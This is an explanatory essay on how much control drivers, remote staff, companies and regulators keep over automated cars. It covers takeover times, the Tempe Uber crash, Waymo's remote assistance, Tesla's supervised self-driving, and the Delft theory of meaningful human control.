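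In the lorry example, suppose the driver pulls out and hits a motorcycle hidden by a dip in the road. An investigator would probably record a misjudged gap as the critical reason, although a no-overtaking line might have prevented the crash. The survey may also have missed mechanical faults, because investigators mostly looked at vehicles from the outside.

Petermeijer objects that the law makes drivers responsible for controlling their cars, so nobody can blame a car that works as designed. He considers it a fallacy to argue for automation from the resulting statistic. His objection doesn't quite fit the NHTSA survey, whose investigators were not deciding who was legally responsible, but the division of work between people and cars had a similar effect. In a car from 2005, the driver did nearly all the watching, judging and steering, so almost any failure, apart from something like a burst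 tyre, was bound to be the driver's. The survey also began with crashes, so it could not count the times when a driver's skill prevented one. A machine that replaces the driver has to prevent those crashes too.

De Winter acknowledges that many researchers prefer to attribute crashes to the whole system of roads, vehicles and rules. He cites the psychologist James Reason, who objected that this view, taken too far, does little to help prevent the next crash.

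The share of these crashes that a machine would have avoided is a more useful measure. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) re-examines more than 5,000 crashes from the same survey, assuming that every vehicle was self-driving, with perfect sensors and no malfunctions. Failures of perception alone account for 23% of the crashes, and drivers incapacitated by drink, drugs, illness or sleep for another 10%. Machines that took the same risks as people might therefore prevent only about a third of crashes. Poor planning and decisions, including speeding and illegal manoeuvres, contributed to about 40%. To prevent those, a machine would have to drive more cautiously than many people choose to.

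A narrower argument for replacing the driver still holds. A machine doesn't drink or fall asleep, and its makers can stop it from speeding. Driver support can provide some of the same protection, for instance through emergency braking or breath-test locks. But if the driver is unconscious, something else has to drive, and support can stop a driver who insists on speeding only by overruling them. Advocates also no longer need the 94% figure, because they can now cite the safety record of driverless cars. Waymo calculates that its taxis had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. A later section examines this comparison.

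### Why Google gave up on driver assistance

Google did not originally plan to remove the driver. According to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), Google lent Lexus cars in the autumn of 2012 to employees who did not work on the self-driving project. They drove to the motorway themselves, settled into a lane and switched on the automation for that part of their commute. They had signed forms promising to pay attention all the time and be ready to take over at any moment, and they knew a camera was recording them.

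The volunteers liked the cars. One said she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner for her family because traffic no longer exhausted her. But they broke their promise to watch the road. One turned round at 65 miles per hour (105 km/h) to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, later told an audience at the Frankfurt motor show that another volunteer had fallen asleep at about 55 miles per hour. According to Business Insider, Krafcik concluded, like Pratt, that better assistance leads to overtrust.

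The company considered features to keep drivers engaged, but was discouraged by how long drivers need to take over. It cited a Virginia Tech Transportation Institute study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely. In an NHTSA study, some took up to 17 seconds, long enough to travel more than a quarter of a mile at motorway speed. Even a driver who responds in time may not know what is happening around the car. In Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*, Krafcik calls the test findings "pretty scary" and says people struggled to take over because they had lost awareness of the situation.

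Google dropped the product and set out to build cars that needed no human intervention. Its later prototype, Firefly, had no steering wheel or pedals.

This was an informal trial with Google's own employees, so it cannot show how often ordinary drivers would behave this way. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the trial alone, since Pratt responded to overtrust by keeping the person driving. Google chose to remove the need for a driver, partly to help people who cannot drive get around, which Guardian cannot do.

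### Journeys for people who cannot drive

Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone in a Firefly from a park to a doctor's office. X describes this as the world's first fully self-driving trip on public roads.

Trips like Mahan's change the comparison between support and replacement. A commuter who switches to a driverless car keeps the strategic choices but gives up the manoeuvres and the steering. A blind person has neither of these to give up, and may gain strategic choices that used to depend on a relative being free to drive. The same applies to an old person who has had to stop driving. For a child the gain is less clear, since a parent may still decide where the car goes.

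Some evidence suggests that people care more about the purpose of a journey than about the driving. In *The Human Agency Driverless Cars Must Preserve*, Brown and Osborn (2019) describe research that began in 2016 for an unnamed carmaker. Their team spent a day or two with each of 32 people in five cities, and also watched people work with automated systems such as surgical robots and self-driving farm machinery. The people they studied were often glad to hand over tedious tasks if this left more time for roles that mattered to them, such as being a good father. Google's commuter with the energy to cook dinner is a similar case.

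But Brown and Osborn also found that a chore for one person can be part of another's identity. A busy parent may find cooking a burden while an aspiring chef sees it as a vocation, and people can differ about driving in the same way. People also wanted to understand what the automation was doing and to be able to intervene, even in tasks they were happy to hand over. The findings are only indirect evidence about driverless cars, because the team dropped its planned rides in them for logistical reasons.

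How much a driverless taxi adds to someone's freedom depends on the alternatives. A blind person can already call an ordinary taxi, so a driverless one helps only if it is cheaper, easier to get or more private, or if it spares them a driver who refuses to carry a guide dog. But a human driver can also help a passenger find the car, load a wheelchair or walk the passenger to the door. A driverless service has to meet these needs in other ways, such as with ramps and clear directions to the pickup point.

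Most people also live where no such service exists. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had 13 operating areas in the United States by November 2026. Someone in a small town far from these areas who has lost their licence still depends on other people for lifts. Waymo's cars were giving more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026), but that total doesn't show how many of the riders were unable to drive.

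### The people who still make decisions

People still make many of the decisions in a driverless car. The rider chooses the destination and can ask the car to pull over early. But the car chooses where and when to stop, so the rider has less control over stopping than a driver who can brake.

Sometimes an outsider has to take over a driverless car, as a police officer did in March 2026 when he needed to move a Waymo taxi at the scene of a shooting. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that the officer got into the front seat after about 30 seconds. He then needed nearly another minute, in contact with Waymo, to switch off the automation and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode took under three minutes.

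Waymo's remote staff have a more regular role. The company's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that reaches roadworks with unusually arranged cones. The car can send a question to a remote worker, who looks at its camera feeds and a three-dimensional picture of its surroundings, and confirms which lane the cones close. In harder cases, the worker can request a particular lane or propose a path. If the car cannot continue, Waymo may send roadside staff to collect it.

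### Remote assistance and remote driving

Waymo calls this remote assistance and distinguishes it from remote driving, in which a distant person performs the dynamic driving task. It explained the difference in a February 2026 letter to Edward Markey, a US senator investigating the industry (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Remote staff answer questions from the car but do not watch it continuously. The car keeps driving while it waits for an answer, and it usually resolves the question before anyone replies. It can also reject the advice. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that path.

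At any time, about 70 remote staff were on duty for some 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars, which is too few to drive the whole fleet. Half of the workforce is in the Philippines, where the typical one-way delay is 250 milliseconds. A car at 30 miles per hour would travel nearly seven metres while its picture reached the Philippines and a command came back, even if the person reacted instantly. That delay could be dangerous if the person were steering remotely around a pedestrian, but it hardly matters when they are answering a question about traffic cones.

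The line between advising a car and driving it is not always clear. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that nobody had used this tool outside training. Tesla's remote staff can go further, taking control and driving at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Markey's office on his investigation. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman objects to Waymo's statement that its vehicle is always "in charge" of the driving task, arguing that a car can be in charge while a person still performs part of the task.

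All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff help. Waymo argued that a count of its cars' requests for help would reveal little about its system, because the cars resolve most of them alone. But Markey had also asked how often human advice changed what a car did, and Waymo could have published that figure. Without it, outsiders cannot judge how much the service depends on people.

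A car's ability to reject a remote worker's advice is also a limited safeguard. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. A car can reject a path that its sensors show is blocked, but when it requests help because it could not interpret the scene, it is less able to check the answer.

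### Who sets the car's appetite for risk

A human driver decides how much risk to take on each trip, but in a driverless taxi the company makes most of that decision in advance. Waymo told Markey that its cars keep strictly to posted speed limits. A rider who is late for a hospital appointment cannot make the car go faster or accept a smaller gap in the traffic. IIHS argues that designers must put safety ahead of riders' preferences if driverless cars are to prevent most crashes.

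The safety case for replacement therefore depends partly on taking a choice away from the people in the car. Supporters of replacement can reply that pedestrians and other drivers never agreed to the risks that a hurried driver takes. The public can also challenge a company's decision more easily than the habits of millions of drivers, although a bad decision can affect thousands of cars at once.

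Regulators can overrule the company too. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's motorways, calling its driving there an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways* (2026). The company then stopped using motorways throughout the United States, Aguilar Prieto reports, and riders as far away as Miami lost their motorway routes.

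## The case for automation that a driver supervises, and whether drivers can do it

A driverless taxi can use a road only if its company and its regulator trust it to drive there alone. Supervised automation doesn't have to meet that standard, because a person handles whatever the machine cannot yet do, so carmakers can sell it to private buyers now for use on most roads. But it is safe only if people can watch a machine drive for hours and still take over within seconds.

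### What carmakers promise

The main promise is relief from tedious work. General Motors and Ford sell hands-free systems, Super Cruise and BlueCruise, which steer and control speed on mapped motorways while a camera checks that the driver is looking ahead. S&P Global Mobility (2026) reports that both companies and the electric carmaker Rivian are adding hands-free systems to more models. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also works on city streets. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) analyses interviews with 99 Tesla drivers, one of whom was glad not to have to "put the gas on and then put the brake on" repeatedly in a traffic jam.

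Supervision also lets a person and a machine catch each other's mistakes. Another driver in the interviews said that when the car in front braked hard, the Tesla braked "faster than I could". The driver can stop the Tesla when it misjudges a junction. The arithmetic is the same as for Guardian, except that the person is the backup. If the machine mishandled one situation in 1,000, and an attentive driver missed one in 100 of those failures, one situation in 100,000 would go wrong.

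Drivers who supervise a system also help to improve it. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes Tesla's strategy as putting cheap hardware in many cars and using the data they collect to refine the software. Some owners have noticed the results, including one who said that automatic lane changes used to cut other drivers off but had become "just about as safe as I am". Owners still have to supervise the system, but Tesla expects the improvement to make this unnecessary. Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026) reports that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in October 2026 that unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars "somewhere around Q2 next year".

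Tesla also presents FSD as helping people who find driving difficult. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Helps a Customer Maintain Independence* (2026) describes a 93-year-old woman who can use it to run errands and visit her son 400 miles away. A footnote adds that the driver must stay attentive and ready to take over at any time. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* mentions a 72-year-old owner who struggles to see at night and says her Tesla kept her from hitting a pedestrian. That is a benefit, but drivers who cannot see a pedestrian will not notice when the car fails to detect one.

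### How owners use it in 2026

Tesla's FSD had 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, 67% more than a year earlier, according to a Chinese report on the company's results, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026). More than three-quarters of new Teslas delivered in North America came with a subscription.

The claim that some owners use FSD for 95% of their trips rests on one person's estimate: Rohullah Hashimi, a full-time Uber driver, said he relies on it about 95% of the time. TechSpot also reports that his score in Uber's app, which tracks behaviour such as braking and acceleration, rose from 70% to 98%. The increase suggests a smoother ride, but it doesn't show whether Hashimi was watching the road. Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) celebrates another owner, David Moss, who drove more than 2,700 miles from California to South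 Carolina without intervening.

Tesla has given drivers conflicting messages about supervision. The company told early users of FSD that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and that they should keep their hands on the wheel. But when an owner asked in December 2025 whether the latest version allowed texting, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Safety experts told Fortune (2025) that this was illegal.

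Some owners supervise closely. One interviewed driver kept a foot by the accelerator nearly all the time to override sudden braking, and felt very safe as a result. Others had largely stopped supervising. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which long experience of reliable automation led Tesla drivers to look around like passengers and, in extreme cases, to fall asleep. The interviews cannot show how common this is. The researchers recruited through Tesla social media groups, and Tesla had chosen early FSD users partly by their safety scores, so these drivers were probably keener than most owners and perhaps more careful.

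Studies that recorded drivers on the road also suggest that people have trouble supervising automation. In a four-week trial that the IIHS and MIT reported in 2020, 20 volunteers used cars with automation for their ordinary trips. Those who had Volvo's Pilot Assist, which steers and controls the speed, were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning. The trial was small, but it followed the same people over time, so the change is harder to attribute to careless people choosing automated cars. De Winter and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Kim and co-workers, which found that drivers felt comfortable doing other things while using systems such as adaptive cruise control, although some had seen the systems brake for no reason or fail without warning.

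### Bainbridge's irony

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising automation is difficult in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, but they can automate only the parts they know how to specify, so they leave the hardest parts to the operator. The operator also has to monitor the machine, and people cannot stay alert for long when almost nothing happens.

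An operator who supervises automation gets less practice. When the automation reaches its limits, something unusual is usually going on, so the operator needs more skill than before to take over, but may have less. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs intervention, may require the most spending on training.

In the debate by de Winter and colleagues, Abbink points out that airlines select their pilots, train them extensively and put two in each cockpit, with checklists and air traffic control to help them. Pilots also usually have much more time to react than drivers do. Someone who buys a car with supervised automation gets a manual and perhaps a short demonstration. After the car has done all the driving on a motorway for an hour, they may have to take over in heavy rain where roadworks begin.

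### Six pitfalls of automation

De Winter and colleagues divide what can go wrong into six pitfalls. Drivers can lose awareness of the road or of what the automation is currently doing (its mode). Being aware of the road means, for example, seeing the indicator of a lorry ahead, understanding that it is about to pull out, and expecting to brake. A mistake about the mode can be just as serious. Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, had used FSD for years when he wrongly assumed that it was on and bent down to pick up his phone. His car veered into oncoming traffic, and he suffered broken bones and a concussion, Carscoops reports.

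Drivers may also lose skill, though the evidence for this is thinner. In a 1958 experiment, people learned to keep a model aircraft level and on target, then stopped practising for up to two years. They were worse when they came back, but recovered within about 15 minutes. That is less reassuring for a driver who has three seconds to steer round a crash than for one who takes up manual driving again on a quiet road. Studies of airline pilots have found that those who fly manually less often have weaker manual skills, but these studies compared existing groups, which may differ in other ways.

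Automation can distribute a driver's workload badly. A supervising driver has almost nothing to do until the automation fails, and then has to work out what has happened and act at once. A phrase from 1975 describes this pattern as "99% boredom and 1% sudden terror". An overloaded person tends to get gradually worse at a task, whereas automation may work perfectly until it meets a situation its designers did not plan for, and then fail completely.

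People also change their behaviour when a technology makes them feel safer. When shipping companies fitted radar in the mid-twentieth century, crews gave up some of the extra safety to save time by sailing faster. Drivers in a 1998 simulator study did the same, driving faster with adaptive cruise control than without it.

Misuse means relying on automation more than its performance justifies. Radlmayr and co-workers tested this in 2018 by giving drivers automation that was either completely reliable or reliable half the time, then putting them in a situation where they had to take over. Drivers who had used the completely reliable system braked later than those who had used the less reliable one or had driven manually. They may have assumed that the car would handle the situation.

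Disuse is the opposite mistake, in which people switch off automation that would help them. False alarms are a common reason, and designers cannot eliminate them, because a system that warns early enough for drivers to respond will often be wrong, while one that waits until it is more certain may warn too late. In one survey, drivers said their assistance systems were annoying or distracting, or that they could stay in the lane without help. A later section covers how people come to trust a car too much or too little.

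These pitfalls don't affect every driver. De Winter and colleagues note that in some experiments, automation improved drivers' awareness of the road when they had a reason to stay attentive. One of the Tesla drivers described the same effect, saying that because the car kept itself in its lane, they could spend more time "seeing threats down the road". The case for supervision would be much stronger if most people used their spare attention this way.

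### How a better system can be harder to supervise

Bainbridge's argument has an awkward consequence for carmakers that plan to improve their systems gradually. If f is the share of situations that the machine mishandles and m is the share of those failures that the driver misses, then the share that goes wrong is

f × m

In the earlier example, f was one in 1,000 and m was one in 100, so one situation in 100,000 went wrong. Suppose a software update cuts f tenfold, to one in 10,000. The driver sees the machine make fewer mistakes, starts to read messages, and now misses half of its failures. One situation in 20,000 then goes wrong, five times as many as before the update.

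Better automation can make driving safer even if drivers pay less attention. If the car makes a tenth as many errors, driving is safer as long as the rate at which drivers miss those errors rises less than tenfold. If the car becomes safe with nobody watching, the driver's attention no longer matters. The danger comes before that point, when the car is reliable enough that drivers relax but still needs them to step in. The remaining failures may also be harder to handle, because engineers tend to fix the common ones first, which leaves drivers to deal with failures they have never seen before.

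Guy Mangiamele, who directs the car-testing firm AMCI Testing, thinks FSD is in that range. He praises its progress but told the New York Times, as quoted by Carscoops, that it will get something wrong at some point, "maybe" after 500 or 1,000 miles. At that rate, a typical American driver, who covers about 13,000 miles a year, would encounter a serious mistake roughly once or twice a month. David Moss's trip covered several times that distance without an intervention. It is good evidence of what the car can do, but drivers also learn from trips like this to stop watching.

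### How long a takeover takes

A 2019 review by Zhang and colleagues covered 129 experiments, most in simulators, that measured how quickly drivers take over from the automation. On average, drivers took a little under three seconds to respond. They were slower when they were holding a phone or looking away from the road, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover. They also responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual alert.

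A car travelling at 110 km/h covers about 30.6 metres per second, so a driver who needs three seconds to respond travels about 92 metres before doing anything. If they then brake firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs another 67 metres to stop. To avoid hitting a stationary lorry by braking, the driver would have to be nearly 160 metres from it when the three seconds began.

Those three seconds cover only the driver's first response. A driver may grab the wheel almost at once without knowing what is in the next lane. Feng distinguishes between looking at the road, understanding it, intending to act and being able to control the car, and notes that these develop at different speeds. This helps explain why the studies that worried Google reported that drivers needed five to eight seconds or more to regain control safely.

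The experiments may also make supervision look easier than it is. In most of them, the car alerts the driver to take over. A Level 2 system often gives no warning, because it may not have detected the problem. The driver then has to spot the problem before the response time starts.

### The Tempe crash

The best-documented failure of supervision occurred on the evening of 18 March 2018, when an automated Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had one operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch it.

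The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents, found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, and it did not correctly predict her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator was looking at a mobile phone and glanced up about a second before the crash.

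The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because of the phone. It also criticised Uber for poor assessment of safety risks, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The car had a camera facing the operator, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

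A test car running unfinished software differs from a Tesla or a Ford, and one crash cannot show how often supervisors fail. But the operator was trained, was at work, and had no reason to think the system was finished. An ordinary owner driving home has less reason to keep watching a car that has made the same trip without trouble for months.

### Cameras that watch the driver

Carmakers try to keep supervisors attentive by monitoring them. Early systems checked whether the driver was holding or turning the steering wheel. Joe Jefferson, who runs two Tesla owners' clubs in California, told reporters that earlier versions of FSD required drivers to move the wheel regularly and gave increasingly strong warnings to those who let go. Tesla now uses a camera inside the car to judge whether the driver is watching the road, according to TechSpot. A camera is a better check because someone can hold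 the wheel while reading a message, but it also lets drivers take their hands off controls they may need.

Warnings change how drivers behave, though perhaps not in the way designers intend. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot, an older and simpler system than FSD, for a month and triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention. After the first week they let far fewer warnings escalate, but the researchers concluded that the drivers had adapted to the warnings so they could carry on with other activities. That version of Autopilot used the steering wheel to check attention, so the result doesn't show how people respond to a camera. The same year, the IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 partially automated systems, including driver monitoring, and judged 11 poor.

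Even better cameras would record only where a person is looking, not what the person has understood. In Feng's example, a user glances up and replies "I'm ready". A system could predict that gaze accurately and still be wrong about whether the person is ready to drive. Some developers hope that a car could keep drivers alert by talking to them. On a test track, conversation changed how sleepy drivers felt and how engaged they looked, but Feng says it is still unclear whether it improves takeovers. A question from the car can also use up attention that the driver needs for the road.

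### Letting the driver look away

Level 3 removes the requirement that people find hardest to meet, which is to keep watching the road while the car drives itself. But the car must detect its own limits early enough to alert the driver, who must then turn from an email or a film and take over in traffic they haven't been following.

The first systems dealt with this by limiting where and how fast they drove. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot gave drivers ten seconds to resume control, according to EVMagz. In Germany it could eventually drive at up to 95 km/h, a speed at which a car covers about 264 metres in ten seconds. In the United States, it worked only on selected motorways in California and Nevada, in good weather and behind another vehicle. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 worked only up to 60 km/h, so it was mainly useful in traffic jams. Abbink estimates that drivers typically need 10 to 30 seconds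 to resume control, and expects that even if cars could give them that long, people would still lose skill and change their behaviour.

Both companies have since withdrawn these systems. Electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reports that BMW planned to drop its version from the 7 Series in April 2026, and Mercedes-Benz has left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class. Heise's *Autonomous Driving* says BMW cited limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand. A Mercedes-Benz spokesperson quoted by InsideEVs also said the system had little benefit for customers, and expected a better system in two or three years.

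The prices help explain the decision. BMW charged €6,000 for Level 3, which let the driver read emails at up to 60 km/h. It charges €1,450 for the supervised system in the iX3, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h. Supervised automation works on far more of the journey, but the driver has to pay attention throughout. Mercedes-Benz has also replaced Drive Pilot with a supervised system, which works in cities. Hogan was impressed by it in a 25-minute test in San Francisco, on a trip that Mercedes-Benz paid for. *I Tried Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro*, his account of the test, notes that the person at the wheel is still legally driving.

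China is still pursuing Level 3, mostly as an experiment. It approved two models in December 2025. One, from Changan, can drive itself in a single lane in congested traffic at up to 50 km/h, according to TechNode's *China grants market access to its first batch of L3 autonomous driving* (2025). The other is BAIC BluePark's Arcfox Alpha S. An official at BAIC BluePark told Yicai Global that earlier "L3 licenses" had allowed only testing, whereas the new permits were for cars that companies could mass-produce and sell (*China Grants First Open Road Permits to Two L3 Self-Driving EVs*). TechInsights (2026) nevertheless describes the programme as tightly regulated trials, not a commercial launch, and lists Stellantis, the owner of Fiat and Peugeot, among the companies that have stopped or frozen their own Level 3 work.

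More products may follow. Volkswagen has a permit to test Level 3 cars in the Chinese city of Hefei and aims to be ready in 2027, but it cannot sell the cars under that permit (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). A mandatory Chinese safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 takes effect in July 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and 4*. General Motors plans to introduce a system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road on an updated 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and later extend it to large petrol SUVs and pickups, but it gave no date for the wider release (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

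## The case that human control need not lie with the driver

Driver support, supervision and replacement each give the person in the driver's seat a different job. A group of philosophers, engineers and psychologists at Delft University of Technology, including Filippo Santoni de Sio, Jeroen van den Hoven, Giulio Mecacci and Simeon Calvert, is less concerned with that job. They want people to stay in control of automated cars, but these people can be designers, regulators and lawmakers as well as drivers. They call their standard meaningful human control. By that standard, having someone at the wheel is neither necessary for human control nor enough to ensure it.

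### The responsibility gap

The theory responds to the "responsibility gap", a problem that the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had some control over it. A machine that learns may act in ways that neither its maker nor its user could foresee or control, so if it hurts someone, there may be nobody to blame.

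Robert Sparrow and others raised the same worry about weapons that choose their own targets. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from that debate, in which campaigners such as Article 36 and Human Rights Watch argued that having a person somewhere in the chain of decisions leading to an attack isn't enough. Most proposals for weapons focused on one operator, such as a military commander. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues write in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) that the road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968 treat control in a similar way, as one person's ability to steer a vehicle directly. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven published a broader theory of meaningful human control, which covers the machine, the people who make, use and regulate it, and the roads and rules around it.

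The Delft group distinguishes four kinds of responsibility gap. After a crash, there may be nobody who deserves blame, or nobody involved who can explain why the car acted as it did. The officials who approved the car may be unable to account for it in public. People may also be unable to meet their duties, like a driver who has to supervise a system that nobody taught them to use.

Some philosophers, including Simpson and Müller (2016) and Tigard (2020), deny that AI creates responsibility gaps, or that such gaps are new or important. If they are right, the theory loses part of its purpose. But Santoni de Sio and colleagues also want human control for safety, because people who are unclear about their responsibilities may be less able and less willing to prevent harm.

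### Tracking and tracing

The first of the theory's two conditions, tracking, is that the car responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, in which the mercury moves with the temperature but not with the humidity. A car tracks a pedestrian's safety if it slows at a crossing because someone is about to step out, but not if it slows only because the crossing is on its map, whether or not anyone is waiting.

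The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the car to both understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its behaviour. An engineer who knows exactly when the car will fail but regards every crash as the driver's problem does not meet this condition, nor does a driver who accepts all the blame without knowing when the car will fail.

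Both conditions are matters of degree, and a different person can satisfy each one. A car might track the reasons of a lawmaker who knows nothing about software, while the person who understands the car and answers for it works for the manufacturer.

### Immediate and distant reasons

People usually have several reasons for what they do. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, give the example of a driver who steers right to leave the motorway and get home, so as to go to bed early and do well at work the next day. They place these reasons on a scale by how closely each bears on what the car is doing. The intention to steer right is at the near end, and the plan to get home is further away. Laws and moral values are at the far end, beyond the three layers of driving that Michon described, and they belong to lawmakers and society as well as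 to the driver.

How near a reason is to a car's response depends only on its place in the order of reasons, not on how many seconds pass before the car responds. A vehicle on Mars might take 14 minutes to respond to an operator on Earth who wants it to avoid a crater, but that intention would still be the nearest reason for its turn.

This scale helps explain why a driver can have working controls and still lack meaningful control. In 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot failed to recognise a lorry crossing its path, and the driver died in the crash. Tesla argued that he had not been monitoring the car properly. The car could respond to his immediate intentions, and would have slowed if he had braked. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car could not act on that because it missed the lorry and could not detect that he was unable to step in. It therefore didn't pull over and stop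 when he ignored its warnings.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also doubt that the driver met the tracing condition. He may not have understood the limits of the system, which Tesla sold as "Autopilot", or his own limits as its supervisor. They describe a more general pattern in which the manufacturer knows the weaknesses of the car and its drivers but uses terms and conditions to pass responsibility to the drivers, who accept it while overestimating both the car and themselves. Keeping hands on the wheel does not solve this, because a driver who wrongly expects the car to brake for a stationary lorry may still react too late to avoid hitting it.

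A driverless fleet might do better. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can bring more human control if it makes the car respond better to the relevant reasons. A taxi that takes its rider to the right place, gives way to pedestrians and keeps to the speed limit is tracking the reasons of the rider, the pedestrians and whoever set the limit. Engineers who know the taxi's limits and accept responsibility for them could satisfy the tracing condition. A regulator could also change the behaviour of a whole fleet, for instance by ordering it off motorways.

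But removing the driver doesn't guarantee any of this. When the Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information, it failed to track the reason for the law. A company could also fail the tracing condition if the engineers who understood its cars had no say in where the cars drove, and the managers who decided this didn't understand the cars.

### A cyclist and a solid line

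In the theory's standard example, an automated car is taking someone to an important meeting when it catches up with a cyclist travelling at half its speed. A double solid line forbids overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty. Suryana's Delft dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), uses this case in its three chapters on how automated cars should plan manoeuvres. The case is based on a real trip in which a Tesla stayed behind a cyclist on such a road.

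| Person | Reasons | What tracking requires of the car |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | To arrive on time and unhurt | To take account of the delay, without letting it outweigh everyone's safety |
| Cyclist | To ride safely, without a car close behind or brushing past | To keep its distance, and to leave plenty of room if it passes |
| Lawmaker | To prevent collisions by keeping traffic in its own lane | To treat the line as a strong reason to stay behind, and to respond to the danger that the line guards against |

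Tracking requires the car to behave differently when the reasons change, even though it cannot fully satisfy all three people. If a lorry appears in the opposite lane, the car no longer has a case for passing, and if the cyclist wobbles, it should drop back. A car that never crosses a solid line responds to the lawmaker's reasons but not to those of the other two. Suryana also criticises systems that learn by imitating human drivers, because they may copy an overtaking manoeuvre without taking account of what made it reasonable.

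Suryana showed a video of the situation to 18 experts on automated vehicles and asked whose intentions should matter most. Of the 17 who gave a ranking, 12 put the cyclist first and five put the lawmaker first. None put the passenger first, who was protected by the car and had only a meeting at stake. The remaining expert refused to rank them, arguing that law and safety should settle the matter.

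Putting the cyclist first may still mean overtaking. Several experts thought that a car following closely for a long time would make the cyclist anxious, and that holding up traffic could create other risks. Only one expert, who was also the only one with a background in automated vehicle law, said outright that the car should stay behind. Another pointed out that British law allows drivers to pass a sufficiently slow cyclist in these conditions, so the lawmaker's reasons also depend on the country.

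Suryana derives an order of priority from these answers, with the safety of the most vulnerable person first. The car should obey the law by default, but may depart from it in a limited way if doing so is safe and benefits road users in general. The passenger's convenience alone does not justify a departure. These are the views of a small group of mostly Western specialists, and a survey of cyclists might produce a different list.

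### Turning reasons into numbers

For a car to use these reasons, engineers have to express them in a form its planning software can process. Suryana gives each person a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the car's behaviour fully respects their reason. The score stays at 1 until the car crosses some limit, then falls exponentially.

The lawmaker's score is 1 while the car is in its own lane. If the car is x metres over the centre line, the score is

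e^(−0.2x)

so one metre over the line gives about 0.82. The score for the person in the car depends on how long they have been stuck within 12 metres of the cyclist. It starts to fall after 10 seconds, and after t seconds it is

e^(−0.2(t − 10))

which gives 0.37 after 15 seconds. The cyclist's score combines distance and time. It falls when the car comes within 8 metres, and falls further if the car stays that close for more than 5 seconds.

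One simulation used these scores to supervise an ordinary planning system. Whenever anyone's score dropped below 0.7, the software had to look for a new path and could treat the forbidden lane as less strictly off limits. Without the scores, the car stayed behind the cyclist and reached its destination in 35 seconds. When the scores were used, the passenger's fell below the threshold after about 11.5 seconds. The car then crossed the line, passed the cyclist and reached its destination in 18 seconds overall. The lawmaker's and cyclist's scores dipped during the pass and recovered afterwards.

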